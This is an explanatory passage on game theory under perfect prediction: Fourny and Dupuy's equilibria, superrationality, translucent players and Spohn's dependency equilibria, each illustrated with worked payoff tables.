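Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can break ties differently, so players who consulted different ones might not predict each other correctly. They speculate that a shared oracle might reasonably model people with a common culture. When players keep their strategies private, the researchers see no convincing reason for any of them to play an equilibrium strategy. For example, someone who has noticed that her opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually chooses rock might sensibly choose paper, although in equilibrium she would choose each option a third of the time.

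## When all parties forecast one another correctly

Players who share a reflective oracle can know each other's policies, but each still treats the others' policies as fixed when she considers changing her own. The same assumption defines the usual solution in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing only her own choice. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny instead have players suppose that if one of them had chosen differently, the others would have forecast that choice and might have acted differently.

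### What would have happened otherwise

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players are going to cooperate. If the row player treats her partner's choice as fixed, she gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so she defects. Her partner reasons in the same way, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. But if her partner would have foreseen her defection, she can't assume that he would still have cooperated.

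Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, states the new assumption as two conditions:

- All players know what everyone will do, and would also have known it if anyone had chosen differently.
- All players are rational, and would also have been rational if anyone had chosen differently.

This assumption is stronger than the common one that everyone is rational, knows that everyone is, and so on, because it also covers choices that nobody makes. Each player is free in the sense that they could have chosen differently, but the others would have forecast that choice too.

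When all players forecast one another correctly, an outcome is possible only if they would still bring it about knowing it in advance. Such an outcome is a fixed point. Both procedures below look for one by eliminating outcomes that someone who foresaw them would have prevented.

### Games played in turns

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, consider games in which players move one at a time, see every earlier move, and never value two outcomes equally. The procedure starts at the first move:

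1. Eliminate an outcome if the player whose turn it is has another option whose remaining outcomes are all better for her.
2. Once only one of her options has any outcomes left, she takes it. Go to the next move and repeat.

In one example, Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. On the usual analysis, Peter expects Mary to take the 2, so he doesn't trust her and both get 0.

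Under perfect prediction, betrayal can't be the outcome, because Peter would have foreseen it and kept his 0 by not trusting Mary. Trusting her can therefore only lead to 1, so he trusts her and she cooperates. When Mary chooses, Peter has already trusted her, and she could take the 2 by betraying him. But she believes that if she were going to betray him, he would never have given her the chance.

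The difference grows in longer games. Suppose a referee adds a dollar to a pot each turn, and Peter and Mary alternately decide whether to take it. Taking the pot ends the game, and the other player gets a smaller sum.

| Turn on which someone takes the pot | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Peter) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (Mary) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 (Peter) | 3 | 1 |
| 4 (Mary) | 2 | 4 |
| 5 (Peter) | 5 | 3 |

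The usual method works backwards from the last turn. Peter would take the pot on turn 5, so Mary should take it on turn 4, so Peter should take it on turn 3, and so on back to turn 1, where Peter takes $1. The new procedure starts at turn 1 and works forwards. Peter would rather take $1 at once than get nothing when Mary takes the pot on turn 2, so we eliminate that outcome. Every remaining outcome after turn 1 gives him more than $1, so he leaves the pot, and Mary then has to leave it on turn 2. On turn 3 the same reasoning eliminates the outcome where Mary takes the pot on turn 4, and the game ends with $5 for Peter and $3 for Mary.

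Working forwards also avoids a well-known puzzle about the usual method, which uses what rational players would do on turn 5 to show that they never get past turn 1. As Fourny and colleagues report, Philip Reny showed in 1992 that in this kind of game, common knowledge of rationality is contradictory at every point off the expected path. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium needs assumptions only about the points the players reach.

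This equilibrium always exists and is unique. It exists because each elimination step removes nothing from the option whose worst remaining outcome is best for the player, so some outcome always remains. That option may still lose outcomes later in the same move, once the worst outcomes of the other options are gone. The equilibrium is unique because, as long as two options have outcomes left, the player's worst remaining outcome belongs to one of them and is worse than everything left in the other, so the elimination continues.

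The equilibrium is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for every player. If such an outcome existed, whatever eliminated it would also have eliminated the equilibrium, because the equilibrium gives every player less.

However, Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium isn't always better for everyone than the result of the usual method. Changing Mary's payoffs in the trust example shows this.

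| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter doesn't trust Mary | 1 | 1 |
| He trusts her and she betrays him | 0 | 2 |
| He trusts her and she cooperates | 2 | 0 |

On the usual analysis, Peter doesn't trust Mary, and both get 1. The new procedure rules out betrayal because Peter would have foreseen it and not trusted Mary, so she would never have had the choice. He therefore trusts her, and she cooperates and gets nothing. On the policy standard, Mary should instead be disposed to betray him, because he would foresee it and not trust her, and she would get 1, an advantage the procedure leaves out.

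### Simultaneous games

For players who choose at the same time, Fourny defines the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. Each round of the procedure has two steps:

1. For each player, find the worst remaining payoff of every option that still has outcomes left. The highest of these is the payoff that the player can guarantee.
2. Eliminate every outcome that gives any player less than she can guarantee.

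The rounds continue until at most one outcome is left. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they go as follows.

| Round | Cooperating guarantees | Defecting guarantees | Eliminated | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 3 and 3, 0 | 2, 2 and 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first round eliminates the outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. A player who knew that she would get 0 by cooperating would have defected, since defecting gives her at least 1 whatever her partner does. In the second round, she knows that both players will make the same choice, so cooperating guarantees her 2. A player who knew that both would defect would therefore have cooperated, which eliminates mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

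Fourny checks separately that cooperating is rational. If the row player had defected, her partner would have known it and defected too, giving her 1 instead of 2. But the second round has shown that rational players who forecast each other can't both defect, so this comparison uses a situation that the assumptions rule out. Fourny therefore uses a logic that allows "impossible worlds", in which ordinary logical laws can fail. He also reports a conjecture that rationality, correct forecasts and perfect logical reasoning cannot all hold in every possible world. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on more than the two conditions stated at the start.

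The procedure doesn't require the players to be in the same position. In another of Fourny's games, the row player chooses D, E or F and the column player chooses A, B or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

F pays the row player most in every column, so the only Nash equilibrium is (F, C), which pays the row player 5 and the column player 6. In the first round of the new procedure, the row player can guarantee 5 and the column player 3, which leaves the outcomes that pay (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). In the second round, they can guarantee 6 and 8, which leaves only (D, A), the outcome that pays (6, 8). Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium, even though the row player chooses D, which F dominates.

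If no player values two outcomes equally, at most one outcome survives. As long as at least two remain, some player still has two options with outcomes left. Her worst remaining outcome is worse than every outcome left under one of those options, so it is eliminated. A surviving outcome is Pareto optimal for the same reason as in games played in turns.

### When nothing survives

Two drivers in the game of chicken head towards each other, and each must go straight or swerve.

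| | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Swerving guarantees a driver 1 and going straight guarantees 0, so the first round eliminates the crash. Each driver can then guarantee 3 by going straight, but no remaining outcome gives 3 to both, so the second round eliminates all the remaining outcomes.

An empty result means that no outcome would still occur if everyone knew it in advance. Suppose both drivers knew that both would swerve. Each could reason that if she had gone straight, the other would have foreseen it and swerved, since a rational driver prefers 1 to 0. She would therefore have gone straight. A driver who knew that she would swerve while the other went straight could reason the same way. In this game, then, at least one driver must be irrational or fail to forecast what the other would do.

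This doesn't tell the drivers how to act. Chicken has Nash equilibria, including one in which each driver goes straight half the time, but Fourny's players can't randomise. His procedure uses only the order in which players rank the outcomes, so it can't use expected values to compare mixed choices.

Fourny reports a computer search of 12 million games in which each player had three options. Of these, 9 million had a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium and about a quarter had none. The search covered only a small part of all such games, and the figure doesn't measure how often the equilibrium exists in the games people face.

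*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) combines the two procedures to cover games in which players see only some of the earlier moves. Once the game is certain to reach a decision, the player making it can eliminate outcomes. If players take turns and see every earlier move, only one player at a time can eliminate outcomes, so at least one outcome always survives. If they choose simultaneously, they all eliminate outcomes from the start and may together eliminate every outcome, as in the game of chicken.

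The exclusion of ties also matters. Fourny suggests removing them by adding small amounts to the payoffs, but in matching pennies these amounts can decide who wins. Suppose a win is worth $1. We add one cent to the first player's payoff when she shows tails and the second shows heads, and one cent to the second player's when both show heads. The procedure then selects heads for both, and the first player wins. If the second player instead gets the extra cent when both show tails, the procedure selects tails for the first player and heads for the second, and the second player wins. The same change would shift the probability of heads in the Nash equilibrium by less than one percentage point.

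### Superrationality and translucent players

Douglas Hofstadter proposed a simpler route to cooperation in a 1983 column in *Scientific American*. It applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the answer, all ideal reasoners must reach the same one. They therefore need to compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice, and should choose the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means cooperating. Hofstadter called such players superrational.

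Fourny proves that whenever a symmetric game has a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, it is the superrational outcome. If the players chose differently in equilibrium, swapping their roles would give a second equilibrium, and there can be only one. Chicken has no such equilibrium, but superrational players both swerve. The two theories disagree about what would have happened if one driver had gone straight. Hofstadter's driver thinks that the other would have gone straight too, and they would have crashed. Fourny's driver thinks that the other would have foreseen her choice and swerved.

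Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass make a weaker assumption. Their players are "translucent", meaning that the others might notice a player's change of mind and respond to it. For example, suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma intends to cooperate and expects her partner to do the same. If she thinks there is a probability *q* that he would notice a switch to defecting and defect as well, switching is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is better if *q* is above 1/2, even if she doesn't think he forecasts her perfectly.

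Halpern and Pass also assume that if a player did change her mind, the others would still be rational, though she might not be. According to Fourny, this assumption rules out an option only if its best payoff is lower than another option's worst payoff. The test is repeated after each elimination. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating yields at most 2 and defecting yields at least 1, so cooperating passes the test. Defecting also passes, so the theory permits either choice.

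Fourny proves that in symmetric games, the weaker assumptions allow whatever the stronger ones select. But his computer search found slightly more than 8,000 asymmetric games in which the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium fails Halpern and Pass's test, less than 0.1% of the games that had such an equilibrium.

### Dependency equilibria

*Dependency equilibria* (2024) recounts that Wolfgang Spohn introduced the concept in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. He starts with a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' choices, instead of asking what would have happened. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every option a player might take has the highest expected payoff, with each option's payoff calculated *given that she takes it*, so in effect all the players follow the evidential standard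 at once.

For the prisoner's dilemma above, one such distribution is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Player defects | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Given that a player cooperates, her partner cooperates with probability 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, so her expected payoff is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which makes the two choices equally good news.

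This equilibrium is one of infinitely many. For any probability *x* of cooperating strictly between 0 and 1, there is a symmetric distribution in which each player expects 1 + *x* from either option. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes the algebraic curve that contains such equilibria when two players have two options each. In larger games, according to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), the solutions to Spohn's equations usually form a set of many dimensions, while Nash equilibria are isolated points. That paper studies a way to narrow the set by specifying which players' decisions may depend on each other.

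Mutual cooperation is a limiting case. If both players are certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on one of them defecting are undefined. The evidential standard has the same problem with options of zero probability. Spohn therefore uses distributions that approach certainty. As *x* approaches 1 in the example, each player expects nearly 2 from either option, and the probability that her partner cooperates given that she defects approaches 1/2. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that the exact definition matters in these cases. Under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with two options each is also a dependency equilibrium, but under a slightly stricter definition, some are not.

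*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses the same method to check whether choices made with certainty form a dependency equilibrium, mixing them with a small and shrinking probability of some other pattern of play. Taking an option that nobody expected is then evidence that the others are following the other pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other pattern is mostly defection, defecting is evidence that one's partner defects, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

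These equilibria therefore require the players' choices to be correlated, but the definition doesn't specify the source of the correlation. A shared signal that assigns each player an action could provide it. But if each player then held the other's choice fixed, the signal would not be enough for cooperation, because each would still do better by defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) connects dependency equilibria to the theory of learning agents. It shows that every dependency equilibrium can also be written as a kind of equilibrium defined in the paper, in which agents receive correlated signals and may treat their own actions as evidence about the others' actions.

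### Whether a choice can make this difference

The main objection to perfect prediction is that it treats a choice as if it could influence the other party's decision. Two players in separate rooms cannot affect each other. Whatever one has decided, the other gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Similarly, once Peter has trusted Mary, she gets 2 instead of 1 by betraying him, and nothing she does can change his decision. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

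Dupuy replies that something can depend on what a person does without being caused by it. As Fourny presents the reply, "if she had chosen otherwise, he would have foreseen it" can be true even though her choice has no effect on the past. His example is a pair of entangled particles in quantum physics. If the measurement on one had given a different result, the measurement on the other would have too, although neither result causes the other.

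Fourny turns this into a decision rule. He keeps the formula of the causal standard but lets the probability of each forecast change with the option. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast would have been correct whichever option the agent took, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. The evidential standard gives the same figures for a perfect forecaster. Fourny maintains that the two rules differ because conditional probabilities measure only correlation, whereas "if she had" statements can hold in one direction and fail in the other. In earlier work, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy blur this distinction by describing the dependence between choice and forecast as symmetrical and statistical.

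The reply shows that a player can believe in this dependence without believing in backward causation, but not that the dependence exists in a particular game. A causal theorist can accept that Peter forecast Mary correctly and still deny that he would have forecast a betrayal if she had been about to betray him. Observing the players won't settle this. If Mary cooperates, we learn that Peter was right, but not what he would have forecast otherwise. Fourny accepts that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, doesn't specify what the forecast would have been if the choice had been different.

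In some cases, a mechanism supports the assumption. Fourny suggests that the agent may be unable to tell whether she is making the real decision or is a simulation run by the forecaster. As Neal argued, her choice might then affect the forecast, but in that case the causal standard can also favour taking one box. In a game Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A program can cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against anything else, so a player who submits a different program changes how her opponent's program acts. Cooperation in both examples can be explained without the unusual assumption about what would have happened.

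Dupuy also argues that the forecasts don't have to be perfect. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) explains that the players only need to believe they are. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma believe this, they both cooperate, and each has correctly forecast the other. But if only one player believes it and cooperates, she gets 0 and the other player gets 3.

Players who reject the assumption could still use the procedure to draft a binding contract, as Fourny and colleagues suggest. The equilibrium would provide the proposed terms, and the contract would change the incentives. For example, two players who would otherwise both defect would each gain by signing a contract to cooperate. This works only when everyone gains. In the modified trust example, Mary would refuse a contract that gave her 0, because without it Peter would not trust her and she would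 get 1.
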